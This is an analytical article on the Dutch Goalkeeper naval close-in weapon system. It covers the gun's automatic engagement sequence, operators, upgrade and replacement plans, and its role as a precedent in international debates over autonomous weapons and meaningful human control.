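# The Goalkeeper naval gun as a precedent in the debate on autonomous weapons

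## How does Goalkeeper find, choose and fire at a target?

Goalkeeper is a Dutch close-in weapon system (CIWS), a short-range, rapid-reaction naval gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft that have passed its outer defences. It shoots down missiles in the last few kilometres before they reach the ship. Its seven-barrelled 30 mm cannon, ammunition and radar fire-control system share one mount. In automatic mode, once the crew has activated it, the system goes from detection to firing without a human order for each target.

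Since 2014, government experts have met in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to consider weapons that pick and attack targets without human intervention. Goalkeeper has been able to do something very similar since about 1980, which is why people with no particular interest in naval gunnery discuss it. Its maker, Thales (2018), counted 63 systems sold to navies in Europe, the Middle East and the Far East.

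Goalkeeper was designed to stop sea-skimming anti-ship missiles, which fly just above the waves so that the curve of the earth hides them from the ship's radar for much of their approach. Some, such as the Russian SS-N-22 Sunburn, reach twice the speed of sound. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a joint report by two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and a committee on international law (CAVV), says that a ship cannot defend itself against incoming missiles without a system that detects and destroys them independently, and gives Goalkeeper as the example. That claim is a little strong, since ships also carry jammers and longer-range missiles, but it holds well for the last few kilometres of a missile's approach. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Materieelprojecten* (2018), a letter to parliament, gives Goalkeeper a somewhat wider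 role: short-range self-defence against air threats, including anti-ship missiles, and against small surface targets.

Hollandse Signaalapparaten, the Dutch electronics firm that is now Thales Nederland, began work on Goalkeeper in 1975. It built the weapon around General Electric's GAU-8/A, the cannon of the American A-10 ground-attack aircraft, and supplied the radar and fire control itself. In 1979 it showed the Royal Netherlands Navy a prototype called the EX-83. Goalkeeper has a 30 mm gun, rather than the 20 mm of Phalanx, the comparable American system, because a damaged supersonic missile may still have enough momentum to hit the ship. The shells have to set off the missile's warhead or break it apart, so one of the main rounds has a tungsten core to pierce the missile, inside a light plastic sleeve that falls away after firing.

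### One engagement, in order

Thales says Goalkeeper "automatically performs the entire process from surveillance and detection to destruction". Watts and Bode (2021) quote this description in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, which covers 28 air defence systems using open sources. They also warn that many technical capabilities are not public and that published accounts of automatic features can be vague or contradictory. The order of Goalkeeper's steps is well known, but the exact thresholds in its software are not.

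The engagement starts with the search radar, which turns once a second and has a reported range of about 30 km. Its beam is narrow horizontally and tall vertically, so it gives a good bearing and distance for an object but not its height. A missile at Mach 2 travels about 680 metres between sweeps.

The system then has to sort the objects it has found. According to published descriptions, Goalkeeper has identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio device that sends a coded query and checks for the right reply. This would make it unusual. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes IFF as uncommon on close-in weapon systems. It adds that in practice IFF can only confirm friends. An object that doesn't reply may be an enemy missile, but it could also be an airliner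 or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

How Goalkeeper distinguishes a threat from other objects in the air has not been published. The nearest public guide is Boulanin and Verbruggen's account of Phalanx, which checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path would hit the defended point, and how fast it is moving. Phalanx engages only objects that are heading for the ship at a speed between a lower and an upper limit, both of which the crew can adjust by hand. Goalkeeper's rules may differ in ways that matter, but the same study finds that air defence systems in general identify incoming threats by trajectory and velocity, so Goalkeeper probably does something similar. Phalanx's three tests concern only how an object moves, so anything that moves like an attacking missile passes them, whatever it is.

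If several objects qualify as targets, the computer ranks them. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, close-in weapons generally engage the most imminent threat first. Sources conflict on how many objects Goalkeeper can track at once. According to NavWeaps, an online reference work on naval guns, it can track up to 30 targets and engage the four most urgent, but another widely repeated figure is 18. Watts and Bode also list 30, but they take the number from NavWeaps, so their entry doesn't independently support it. Since Goalkeeper has only one gun, it must engage the four targets one after another.

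A second radar tracks the first target in the queue closely enough to aim the gun. It operates in the I and K bands, according to Janes, the defence publisher. Using two bands helps the system detect jamming and reduces clutter, the stray reflections from the sea that can hide a low-flying missile.

Goalkeeper's computer has to predict where the missile will be when the shells reach it. According to NavWeaps, a tungsten-cored shell takes 0.94 seconds to travel 1,000 metres, and a Mach 2 missile moves about 640 metres in that time. If the missile swerves while the shell is in flight, the prediction will be wrong. For this reason, the modernisation of the Dutch guns, contracted in 2012 and tested at sea in 2018, included new prediction software.

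The gun then fires at up to 4,200 rounds a minute while the tracking radar monitors the line of fire and commands small corrections.

Thales states that Goalkeeper selects the next priority target automatically, so the software must contain some test for when to move on from the current one. The test is not public, but it presumably uses the radar track, since a missile that breaks up or falls into the sea no longer approaches the ship. NavWeaps adds that the system keeps each burst as short as it can, to engage as many targets as possible.

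Most of the evidence that this sequence works comes from trials reported by Goalkeeper's maker, Thales. Thales stated that in the 2018 sea trials, a modernised Goalkeeper detected, tracked and eliminated propeller and jet drones flying both older and newer kinds of attack path, and did the same with surface targets. These are fair tests of the sequence, though a target drone in a planned trial is easier to handle than a surprise attack.

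### How much time there is

Goalkeeper is widely reported to take 5.5 seconds from automatic detection to kill against a Mach 2 sea-skimming missile. The reported engagement starts when the missile is 1,500 metres away and ends at 300 metres. Watts and Bode list a similar response time of 5 to 6 seconds. Only the navies and the company can check these numbers, but they are enough for a rough timetable.

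| Time since detection | Distance of the missile | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | about 4,000 m | Automatic detection (distance calculated from the other figures) |
| 3.7 s | 1,500 m | Engagement starts |
| 5.5 s | 300 m | Kill |
| 5.9 s | 0 m | Impact, if the gun has failed |

The missile crosses the 1,200 metres between the start of the engagement and the kill in about 1.8 seconds. At 70 rounds a second, the gun fires about 120 rounds in that time, a tenth of the 1,190 in the magazine. Military Periscope's *30-mm GE-30 Goalkeeper CIWS* rounds the magazine's capacity up to 1,200. Continuous fire would empty the magazine in 17 seconds.

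NavWeaps gives a much lower figure of about 0.2 seconds of fire per engagement, which would be only 14 rounds. The two figures could both be right if the gun uses 120 rounds when it fires for the whole 1.8 seconds, and 14 when a single short burst is enough. Short bursts would be necessary against more than one missile. NavWeaps reports a belief that Goalkeeper can handle two pairs of sea-skimmers five seconds apart, and when two missiles arrive together, the gun has to fire at both within the same 1.8 seconds.

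Other published figures are less consistent. One commonly given minimum range for the gun is 350 metres, which would rule out a kill at 300 metres, but NavWeaps gives a minimum of 150 metres. All of these figures are best treated as approximate.

Goalkeeper may also have to turn its gun in the 3.7 seconds before the engagement starts. The mount turns at about 100 degrees a second, according to NavWeaps, so a gun pointing directly away from the target needs nearly two seconds to swing round.

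Goalkeeper reportedly needs 5.5 seconds, but a crew can have more warning than that. A Mach 2 missile that the search radar detected at its full range of 30 km would still be 44 seconds away, and a slower missile would leave longer. Sea-skimming missiles appear later because they stay below the horizon, so the actual warning lies somewhere between 5.5 and 44 seconds, depending on the missile, the height of the radar and the state of the sea. A person who had to approve each shot could easily use up the time that the gun needs.

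### What the crew does

The crew does much of the work before any missile appears. They load the magazine from below deck, which reportedly takes nine minutes for a full load, so they cannot count on reloading during an attack. They can select the rate of fire, and they set the boundaries within which the system may shoot. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that crews of air defence systems in general keep the systems supplied with the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, and use these paths to mark out zones where it is safe to fire.

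The crew also chooses how automatic the system should be. Boulanin and Verbruggen distinguish two modes of engagement in air defence systems. In the first, an operator must approve every launch. In the second, the system, once activated, fires by itself within set parameters while an operator supervises and can abort. They say they assume that close-in weapons normally run in the second mode, because these weapons are the last line of defence.

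The Dutch ministers of foreign affairs and defence gave a slightly different account when they asked the AIV and CAVV for advice. In *Adviesaanvraag over autonome wapensystemen* (2015), they wrote that how far operators set Goalkeeper to "automatic" depends on the security environment and the threat. The greater the threat and the faster the response has to be, the more automatically the system must work. On this account, the gun is fully automatic only in dangerous moments. The ministers added that the system remains under its operators' control. They were in a better position to know Dutch practice, but their letter is also a political document, written to reassure. Neither source gives the rules of engagement, which Watts and Bode name as one of the main things that outsiders do not know about air defence systems.

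A commander decides whether to activate Goalkeeper, and the operators then monitor it. They have a console and a camera that serves as a backup to the radar. The modernisation replaced the console. According to Dutch press reports that Watts and Bode cite, the new one lets the operator track and engage fast surface targets by hand. Manual control makes sense for these targets because a speedboat is far slower than a missile and much easier to confuse with something harmless.

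The crew can stop the system at any time, but people disagree about how much this matters when an engagement lasts a few seconds.

### Rules, critical functions and the loop

In automatic mode, Goalkeeper acts entirely on rules that engineers wrote and limits that the crew set. Boulanin and Verbruggen trace this principle to the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed during the Second World War, and they find that radars and fire-control systems have improved since then but still work the same way. Goalkeeper does not use machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, and it does not learn from one engagement how to conduct the next. The AIV and CAVV even write that such a weapon makes no decisions at all, but carries out actions based on human-defined rules in response to signals from its sensors. For example,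 people decide in advance that it will attack incoming missiles, and the software selects the particular missile.

The debate on autonomous weapons is nevertheless about that last step. The AIV and CAVV, following the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and the International Committee of the Red Cross, define a weapon's critical functions as selecting a target and applying force to it. Navigation and in-flight refuelling are not critical functions, however advanced the automation. In automatic mode Goalkeeper performs both critical functions itself.

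Writers usually describe the human role by where the person is relative to the "loop", the process of selecting and engaging a target.

- With a human **in the loop**, a person must select or approve each target before the weapon engages it. The AIV and CAVV's examples include the Tomahawk cruise missile, which flies to a target that someone has chosen.
- With a human **on the loop**, the weapon selects and engages targets itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Goalkeeper is one of their two examples here, along with the Patriot air defence system.
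- With a human **out of the loop**, the weapon selects and engages targets itself and no person can stop the attack once it is activated. Their example is the Israeli Harpy, which searches an area for enemy radars and attacks those that match its programmed criteria.

Whether a human is in the loop or on the loop depends on the gun's setting as well as the machine itself. An air defence gun has a human in the loop when it waits for an operator's approval, and a human on the loop once the crew switches it to automatic. The label "on the loop" therefore describes Goalkeeper in automatic mode, which is the mode that interests the diplomats.

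The two Dutch bodies later dropped this vocabulary because it had not helped international efforts to agree on concepts and regulation. The AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022) instead uses a scale of five levels, from a human who selects every target to a weapon that needs no human involvement after activation. Goalkeeper in automatic mode would fall at the fourth level, where a weapon selects and engages targets under the supervision of a person who can override its choices and abort the attack.

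## Which navies have used Goalkeeper, and when does it leave service?

Ten navies have used Goalkeeper at sea, and seven still have it. The Dutch navy saw the prototype in 1979 but didn't order its first ten systems until 1985, followed by three more in 1986. Thales counted 63 sales by 2018, while Shephard Media's *Netherlands sets out schedule for naval point defence after Goalkeeper*, from 2021, gives a figure of about 70.

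Only the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Qatar put Goalkeeper on their own new ships. Most other operators got it by buying used Dutch ships that already had it. For example, the Netherlands built eight Karel Doorman-class frigates and sold two each to Belgium, Portugal and Chile.

| Navy | Ships with Goalkeeper | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 4 De Zeven Provinciën-class and 2 Karel Doorman-class frigates, 2 amphibious ships, 1 support ship | 1980s to now |
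| Belgium | 2 Karel Doorman-class frigates | 2007 to now |
| Portugal | 2 Karel Doorman-class frigates | 2009 to now |
| Chile | 2 Karel Doorman-class frigates; earlier also 2 Jacob van Heemskerck-class | 2005 to now |
| Peru | Supply ship *Tacna*, formerly the Dutch *Amsterdam* | 2014 to now |
| Qatar | 4 Vita-class fast attack craft | 1990s to now |
| South Korea | 12 destroyers of three classes, amphibious ship *Dokdo* | 1990s to now |
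| United Kingdom | 4 Type 22 frigates, 2 aircraft carriers, 2 amphibious ships | 1988 to 2015 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 Kortenaer-class frigates | 1990s to 2000s |
| Germany | Frigate *Karlsruhe* | mid-1990s |

Lists of operators go out of date quickly. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American advocacy group, still counts Britain and the Emirates as users, although the Royal Navy has given up the gun and the Emirates have retired both frigates that carried it. Chile has also retired its two Jacob van Heemskerck-class ships. The evidence for Peru and Qatar is limited, because reference works show Goalkeeper on their ships but don't prove that the guns still work.

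The German navy used Goalkeeper briefly, on *Karlsruhe*, while the ship served in the Adriatic in the mid-1990s. It later fitted the ship with the Rolling Airframe Missile (RAM) instead. The Dutch chose the same missile about 25 years later.

### What it has fired at

The Netherlands sent frigates with Goalkeeper to the Gulf during the 1990–91 war. There is no public record of the gun shooting down a missile in combat, there or anywhere else.

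There is no public record of Goalkeeper hitting the wrong target either, although other air defence systems have done so. This is mildly reassuring, since a navy would struggle to hide the loss of an airliner or a friendly aircraft. But nobody publishes how many hours the guns have spent in automatic mode, or how much other traffic was nearby. A weapon that rarely runs in automatic mode near civilian aircraft will have few accidents even if it is bad at telling aircraft from missiles.

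The evidence that Goalkeeper can hit a missile comes from trials. In live-fire exercises it has reportedly shot down Harpoon and Exocet anti-ship missiles as well as target drones. A Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance page also describes an American test in which Goalkeeper intercepted all three missiles fired within its range. However, the page gives the gun's maximum range as 2,000 km, presumably meaning metres, so it is not a reliable source.

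The Dutch navy used Goalkeeper off Somalia to destroy several pirate boats and skiffs it had already seized. These are the best-known targets the gun has destroyed outside trials and exercises. People had chosen every boat beforehand and were in no hurry, so the sinkings are evidence of the cannon's firepower, not of how well its automatic mode works.

### The upgrade

On 29 November 2012 Thales announced a contract to modernise 16 Dutch Goalkeepers and keep them in use until 2025. According to Shephard Media's *Thales wins Netherlands Goalkeeper modification contract*, Thales was to modify the first gun in 2015, and the Dutch navy was to modify the other 15 at its base in Den Helder. The contract also included an option to modify the two Belgian systems, which would keep both navies' guns identical and make maintenance easier.

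The upgrade replaced ageing parts and was meant to make Goalkeeper more effective against speedboats and the newest missiles. For the missiles, it got new algorithms for predicting a target's path, along with colour and infrared cameras. Richard Scott's *Netherlands sets out plans for Goalkeeper CIWS replacement* also lists a video-tracking unit and a new operator console. For speedboats, Thales improved the surface mode and offered a new frangible round, which breaks into fragments. Goalkeepers can also work together better than before, which matters on ships that carry two.

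The project ran late and over budget. The first modernised gun was ready in 2016, when the navy put it aboard the frigate *Evertsen* for tests, and it passed its sea trials in March 2018. The reported overrun in 2015 was €700,000, which reportedly contributed to a loss at Thales Nederland that year. That may be only part of the cost, because it seems a small sum to push a large electronics firm into a loss, and the regional newspaper *Tubantia* reported a setback of millions in its headline.

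The Dutch defence ministry started the project to replace Goalkeeper in 2018, the same year as the sea trials.

### The Dutch replacement plan

Barbara Visser, then state secretary for defence, sent parliament the replacement plan on 14 January 2021. The ministry had concluded that a modern close-in weapon needs guided ammunition, and Goalkeeper fires unguided shells (Defensie, 2021). The ministry also worried that an enemy might fire many missiles at once to overwhelm the ship.

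It chose two weapons that complement each other:

- RAM is a short-range missile that steers itself to the target and needs no guidance from the ship after launch.
- DART is a 76 mm shell that a new Thales radar, Pharos, guides in flight.

The ministry and the research institute TNO had compared eight combinations of sensors and ammunition, and only this one met the requirements. Visser admitted that it might not work against artillery and mortar shells. The ministry left lasers out of the comparison because it considered them too immature.

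The navy originally planned to refit one ship a year from 2025, starting with RAM and the 76 mm gun, and to add Pharos in 2028 and 2029. The ministry expected to pay between €100 million and €250 million. It dropped an earlier idea of putting a second Goalkeeper on each air-defence frigate because this would have added too little for its cost.

In a letter of 30 May 2024, Defensie (2024) postponed installation from 2025–2030 to 2028–2032. The project depended on the design of new anti-submarine frigates, and suppliers needed more time for the radar, missiles and fire control. The ministry had also added ships to the plan in 2022. By October, Defensie (2024) put the budget at between €250 million and €1 billion and expected the first Pharos radar no earlier than 2031.

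The October letter describes the Goalkeepers as technically and operationally outdated. Under its plan, they stay on six of the nine Dutch ships that carry them, because the ministry thought those ships had too little life left to justify new weapons. In May 2025, Defensie (2025) said the first air-defence frigate would leave service in 2034 and the last in 2037.

The ministry's latest official account, its project overview of May 2026 (Defensie, 2026), still lists Goalkeeper on all the same classes of ship and says that replacement on some of them will begin in 2027. It reports no completed removal. The ministry has decided to install RAM earlier than planned on two air-defence frigates, *De Ruyter* and *Evertsen*, but is still preparing to buy DART and Pharos. Together with the earlier papers, the overview gives the following plan.

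| Dutch ships | What happens to Goalkeeper | When |
|---|---|---|
| *De Ruyter*, *Evertsen* | RAM replaces it | From 2027 at the earliest |
| Support ship *Karel Doorman* | RAM and DART replace it | From 2031 |
| *De Zeven Provinciën*, *Tromp* | Stays until the ship retires | From 2034 |
| Amphibious ships *Rotterdam*, *Johan de Witt* | Stays until the ship retires | *Rotterdam* in 2030–31, on the 2021 plan |
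| 2 Karel Doorman-class frigates | Stays until the ship retires | Depends on the new frigates |

The last row is the least certain. In 2021 the ministry expected these two frigates to leave service in 2027–28. The first of their replacements will now arrive in 2033, because the builders had to change the original design after it turned out to be unstable. The old frigates must either stay in service longer than planned, with their Goalkeepers, or leave a gap in the fleet.

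Goalkeeper thus has no single end date in the Dutch navy. Since *De Zeven Provinciën* and *Tromp* are to keep theirs, the last Dutch guns will probably leave service in the mid-2030s, about ten years later than the upgrade was meant to last. Even the ships with the longest future get only half of the new system, partly because the air-defence frigates have no room for the 76 mm gun and its radar.

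Belgium is tied to the same timetable. Its new frigates are identical to the Dutch ones and will carry RAM and DART. The Netherlands is buying the weapons for both navies, and Belgium is paying for its share.

### Whether the successors are less automatic

The Royal Navy replaced Goalkeeper on the amphibious ship *Albion* with Phalanx, another automatic gun, which it already had on other ships.

South Korea is also staying with an automatic gun. Its ships carry about 17 Goalkeepers, more than the Dutch upgraded, but it has put Phalanx on newer ships such as the amphibious *Marado*. In 2021 its arms procurement agency chose the firm LIG Nex1 to develop a domestic successor, CIWS-II, by 2027. The design keeps a 30 mm cannon but replaces the rotating search radar with fixed panels that scan electronically, so it does not have to wait for an antenna to turn. CIWS-II is mainly for new warships,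 and South Korea appears not to have announced when Goalkeeper will leave the older ones. CIWS-II will almost certainly have an automatic mode, because it will have about as little time to react as Goalkeeper.

The Dutch case is better documented because Visser addressed the question in the 2021 letter. Visser wrote that the new system can respond automatically when a threat leaves little time to react, if the commander has approved that setting. Visser added that Goalkeeper already works this way, and concluded that there is "meaningful human control", the disputed standard that many states and campaigners want for any use of force. The commander exercises this control by deciding whether to allow automatic fire, not by deciding whether to fire at each missile.

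RAM also moves some of the work of aiming from the ship to the missile. A Goalkeeper operator who sees a mistake can stop the gun, and the shells already in the air will fly on to where the computer aimed them. A RAM keeps correcting its own course towards the target after launch. DART depends on the ship's radar for guidance throughout its flight.

RAM's longer range could give people a larger part in the decision to fire. Its published range is about 9 km, several times the distance at which Goalkeeper opens fire, and an incoming Mach 2 missile takes about 13 seconds to cover that. If the ship's sensors detect the missile early enough, an operator might have time to approve a launch. The Dutch ministry has not promised to use the time that way, and the crew would still have reason to switch to automatic against a sea-skimming missile that appears late, or several missiles at once.

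## Is Goalkeeper an autonomous weapon, and does its operator control it?

Whether Goalkeeper counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. Nobody seriously disputes what the gun does in automatic mode, but people disagree about whether "autonomous" means only that a weapon selects and attacks its own targets, or also that nobody can stop it or that it can reason about its task. Boulanin and Verbruggen collected several official definitions, and Goalkeeper meets some but not others.

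| Whose definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Goalkeeper in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, 2012 | Once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention | Autonomous |
| International Committee of the Red Cross, 2015 | It selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Autonomous |
| AIV and CAVV, 2015 | It selects and engages targets without human intervention, and nobody can stop the attack | Not autonomous |
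| British Ministry of Defence, 2017 | It understands higher-level intent and can choose between courses of action | Not autonomous |

The AIV and CAVV write that their definition reflects those of other bodies, including the Red Cross and the American defence department. But neither of those two requires that the attack be unstoppable. The Dutch bodies added that condition, and it is the only reason Goalkeeper falls outside their definition.

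### What SIPRI found

The SIPRI study is a broad survey of autonomy in existing weapons, but it contains little about Goalkeeper. Boulanin and Verbruggen briefly mention Goalkeeper and Phalanx as examples of close-in weapon systems, then describe Phalanx in detail. Their appendix lists 19 air defence systems that can engage targets autonomously. The list includes Phalanx, with 22 user countries, and the Russian AK-630, but not Goalkeeper.

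The likely reason is how they collected their data. They reviewed published literature, interviewed experts and built a dataset of 381 military systems, some of them unarmed, in use or under development in 12 countries. The Netherlands was not one of the 12, although its foreign ministry helped pay for the study. They also say the dataset is not comprehensive, so Goalkeeper's absence from the list is not evidence that the gun lacks an automatic mode.

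The study is more useful for showing how common such weapons are. Boulanin and Verbruggen found automatic air defence systems in at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type. They also found that most weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves are defensive.

They ask which functions a weapon performs by itself, rather than whether the whole weapon is autonomous. On this approach, Goalkeeper has a great deal of autonomy in targeting but none in movement, since it goes wherever the ship goes. Their glossary separates autonomous systems, which can work out different courses of action, from automatic ones, which follow prescriptive rules. Goalkeeper looks automatic by that test, but they warn that experts contest the boundary and that it has proved difficult to measure.

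Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that close-in weapons normally run with a human on the loop. This is a reasonable inference, but they had too little information to compare the rules of engagement of different systems, and they did not watch any Goalkeeper crew at work.

### The Dutch definition and the "wider loop"

The AIV and CAVV looked at the operator's role more directly. In April 2015, the Dutch government had asked them what part autonomous weapons might play and what meaningful human control could contribute. A joint committee under Marcel Urlings, a retired lieutenant general, wrote their report and consulted outside experts, including a scientist from TNO and a programme director of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation.

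The committee acknowledges that a human who is only on the loop may not be able to prevent a wrong engagement, because engagements are so short. The operator can still switch the system off afterwards, or step in if the software fails or someone hacks it. A Goalkeeper operator may well be too late to stop a first mistake, then, but has a fair chance of stopping a second.

The AIV and CAVV accept this partly because they consider the gun indispensable. They also put the risk of undesirable side effects at "minimal to almost non-existent", because the gun deals with one kind of threat in simple surroundings. They add that anyone can use a weapon in a setting it was not intended for.

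The AIV and CAVV's definition covers only weapons whose attack, "once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention". This includes the Israeli Harpy and excludes Goalkeeper, but Goalkeeper's exclusion depends on what counts as an attack. If an attack is the whole period in which the gun is active, the crew can stop it. If it is one engagement, with about 1.8 seconds of firing, they often can't, and Goalkeeper comes close to meeting the definition. In their legal chapter, the AIV and CAVV describe an attack as a use of force against an opponent, whether offensive or defensive, which fits a single burst better than a watch of several hours.

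They also make an argument that doesn't depend on the stop button. They distinguish a narrow loop, in which the weapon selects and engages a particular target, from a wider loop, the whole process of planning and deciding on the use of force. In the wider loop, people set objectives, choose the type of target, pick a weapon, consider the danger to civilians and decide whether to deploy. On this view, a Goalkeeper commander decides to use force when activating the gun, which is earlier than a rifleman, who decides just before pulling the trigger.

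This demands a lot of the commander, who must know how likely the system is to misread its sensors and whether its settings could allow it to attack false targets. A commander who uses the weapon in unsuitable conditions can be held accountable for the result. The AIV and CAVV also say that an operator who merely presses a button when it lights up, with no other information, does not have meaningful human control.

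Others wanted more than this. Article 36, a British campaign group, argued for human control over each attack. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a quick way to abort. The AIV and CAVV replied that soldiers have fired without perfect knowledge of the target since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons have made it possible to abort an attack in flight.

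That is a fair answer to a demand for perfect knowledge, but the wider loop exists for nearly every weapon, including the Harpy, because somebody always decides to deploy the weapon, so having one does not mean Goalkeeper is under better control than weapons the two bodies do call autonomous. Goalkeeper's narrow task, fixed mounting and short range are better grounds for treating it differently, because they make it easier to foresee what the gun will do once it is active.

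### Did the definition change?

The AIV and CAVV kept the 2015 definition essentially word for word in their 2022 report. But they now distinguish fully autonomous weapons, which they want to ban, from semi-autonomous ones, which they would allow under meaningful human control. They call Goalkeeper semi-autonomous.

They also call the Harpy semi-autonomous, although in 2015 it was their main example of a weapon that nobody can stop. If that is still true, the Harpy meets the definition they kept, yet it is in the category they would allow. In practice, the line has moved in a way that makes Goalkeeper look more securely permitted than before.

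The 2022 report is more helpful on when to allow a lot of autonomy. The AIV and CAVV list as conditions the type of target, the duration of use, the size of the area, the presence of civilians and the operator's ability to understand and intervene. They think far-reaching autonomy could be acceptable for purely defensive systems that stop incoming projectiles, such as ship defences against missiles. They are more doubtful about lethal force against people.

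Goalkeeper fits the example only partly. Watts and Bode list its targets as anti-ship missiles, aircraft and fast surface vessels, and the last two usually have people aboard. A crew that uses automatic mode only against missiles stays within the example, but that limit comes from how the crew uses the gun, which can also engage aircraft and vessels.

The government replied in a letter to parliament from the ministers of foreign affairs and defence, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022). They agreed to work for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but warned against a definition so broad that it would cover systems "vital to our national security, such as the Goalkeeper and the Patriot", or so narrow that the ban would have no practical effect.

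It is normal for a government to protect weapons it relies on. But this means the definition has to exclude Goalkeeper, so it can't serve as independent evidence that the gun is under control.

Hoekstra and Ollongren also declined to endorse any specific definition of meaningful human control. They wrote that the degree of control needed depends on the situation, and that a missile over the open sea calls for less than a chaotic fight in a crowded city. This is sensible, but it is in some tension with Visser's statement in a letter to parliament the year before that there is meaningful human control over Goalkeeper's successor.

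### Supervision in name only?

Watts and Bode compiled their catalogue of air defence systems to support a longer 2021 study, *Meaning-less Human Control*. The study argues that decades of automation have left the operators of these systems with a very small part in decisions about particular targets. To exercise real control, an operator has to understand how the system chooses targets, know what is happening around it, and have the ability and the time to question what the system proposes.

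The catalogue's entry on the French Crotale describes the operator's role as a veto with a time limit. The Goalkeeper entry has no such description and instead lists labels from other sources, ranging from "fully autonomous" to "completely automatic", apparently for the same behaviour.

Watts and Bode also suggest that the modernisation of the Dutch guns may have given automation a larger part in selecting and engaging targets. They rely on Dutch press reports that the new version detects targets and switches between them faster. If the reports are right, the operator now has a shorter pause between targets, and that pause is the best chance to notice that the gun has fired at the wrong thing.

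This evidence is limited because Watts and Bode relied on open sources and do not know the rules of engagement. If a Goalkeeper crew had excellent training and switched to automatic only in real danger, the catalogue entry would be the same. Their argument applies to Goalkeeper mainly because Goalkeeper is a type of weapon that leaves operators little time. The best evidence on whether supervision works comes from accidents with other systems.

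### What went wrong with other systems

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly detected that the aircraft was climbing and sending signals on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress and already expecting an attack, mistook it for a combat aircraft descending towards them. Officers, not Aegis, decided to shoot. A rule that allowed fire only at objects on course to hit the ship might well have spared the airliner.

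Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that human supervision does not guarantee reliable use, and can cause problems when training is poor or the display is too complex. This suggests that putting a person in the loop would not be enough to make a gun like Goalkeeper safe.

In the Patriot accidents of 2003, the machine made the first error. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot system misclassified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was apparently not working. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. People outside the crew had chosen these criteria, which made the misclassification likely.

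On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. The battery was reportedly in automatic mode, and an order to ready the launchers was enough to make it fire. Again the system misidentified an aircraft, but people also failed to foresee what their order would do.

Phalanx is the closest comparison, because it does the same job as Goalkeeper in much the same way. Four accidents are well documented.

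| Ship | What happened | Who or what erred |
|---|---|---|
| USS *Antrim*, 1983 | The gun hit a target drone, and debris struck the ship and killed a civilian instructor | No wrong target; the drone was too close when it broke up |
| USS *El Paso*, 1989 | The gun fired again at a drone that was already falling, and rounds hit USS *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer | The machine, in treating the drone as a threat; people, in having a ship in the line of fire |
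| USS *Jarrett*, 1991 | During an Iraqi missile attack, the gun fired at radar decoys from the battleship *Missouri*, and four rounds hit the battleship | The machine |
| Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri*, 1996 | The gun shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target; both crew members ejected safely | An officer, in ordering fire too early; the machine, in locking on to the aircraft |

Three of the four accidents happened in planned exercises, where the crews knew what to expect and had good reason to pay attention, yet they did not stop the gun before it did damage. The *Jarrett* accident is the most worrying for Goalkeeper because the gun was defending its ship in a real attack, with a friendly ship nearby.

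But four accidents are not many for a weapon that 22 countries have used since about 1980. They show that close-in guns can make such mistakes, but not how often.

### What a stop switch is worth

Human Rights Watch, a leading campaigner for a ban, argued in 2025 that the value of a stop switch depends on how much time the operator has to use it. In 2012, it had similarly classed a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop.

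The objection is strong when the target is a fast missile. An operator would have to notice the engagement, realise that the target is wrong and act, all within the reported 5.5 seconds from detection to kill. But if the object is a Mach 2 missile flying at the ship, the operator rarely has reason to stop the gun. The mistakes that matter most involve slower targets, such as airliners, helicopters and friendly aircraft. An airliner at 250 metres a second takes about two minutes to cover the 30 km range of Goalkeeper's search radar. An attentive operator could use that time to stop the gun or, better, to keep it from engaging at all.

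So the switch is more useful in the cases where it is most needed than one would expect from the 5.5-second figure, but only if somebody sees the mistake. The *Vincennes* crew had minutes and correct data, and the Patriot crew had about a minute, but neither used the time well. When a friendly ship is behind the target, as in the *Jarrett* case, there is far less time, because the error begins only when the gun picks its target.

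Defenders of Goalkeeper can reply that a stop switch is only one form of control. A crew also controls the gun by keeping it off near civilian traffic, blocking it from firing toward friendly ships, and limiting what it may engage. These limits don't depend on anyone reacting in time, so a blocked sector would have protected *Missouri* better than even a very alert operator.

This is a good reply, and probably the best argument that people control Goalkeeper, but it depends on the limits being right for the situation. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado also had limits, but they were too broad. Goalkeeper's settings are secret, so outsiders can't judge whether navies choose them well.

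If control lies mainly in decisions made beforehand, much of the responsibility does too. The AIV and CAVV write that a commander can be liable for knowingly activating a weapon whose effects nobody could reasonably predict, while an operator is not liable for a malfunction that nobody could have foreseen. They accept that in some cases everyone may have done their job properly, and no individual would be liable for the deaths. For such cases they suggest strict liability, which would make the state answer for the damage even if it was not at fault and would require a new treaty.

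## What does Goalkeeper prove in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons?

Goalkeeper is good evidence that a ban on every weapon that picks its own targets would be too broad. It is much weaker evidence that such weapons should be exempt from regulation. In September 2026, the states in the CCW talks agreed on a definition that seems to cover Goalkeeper.

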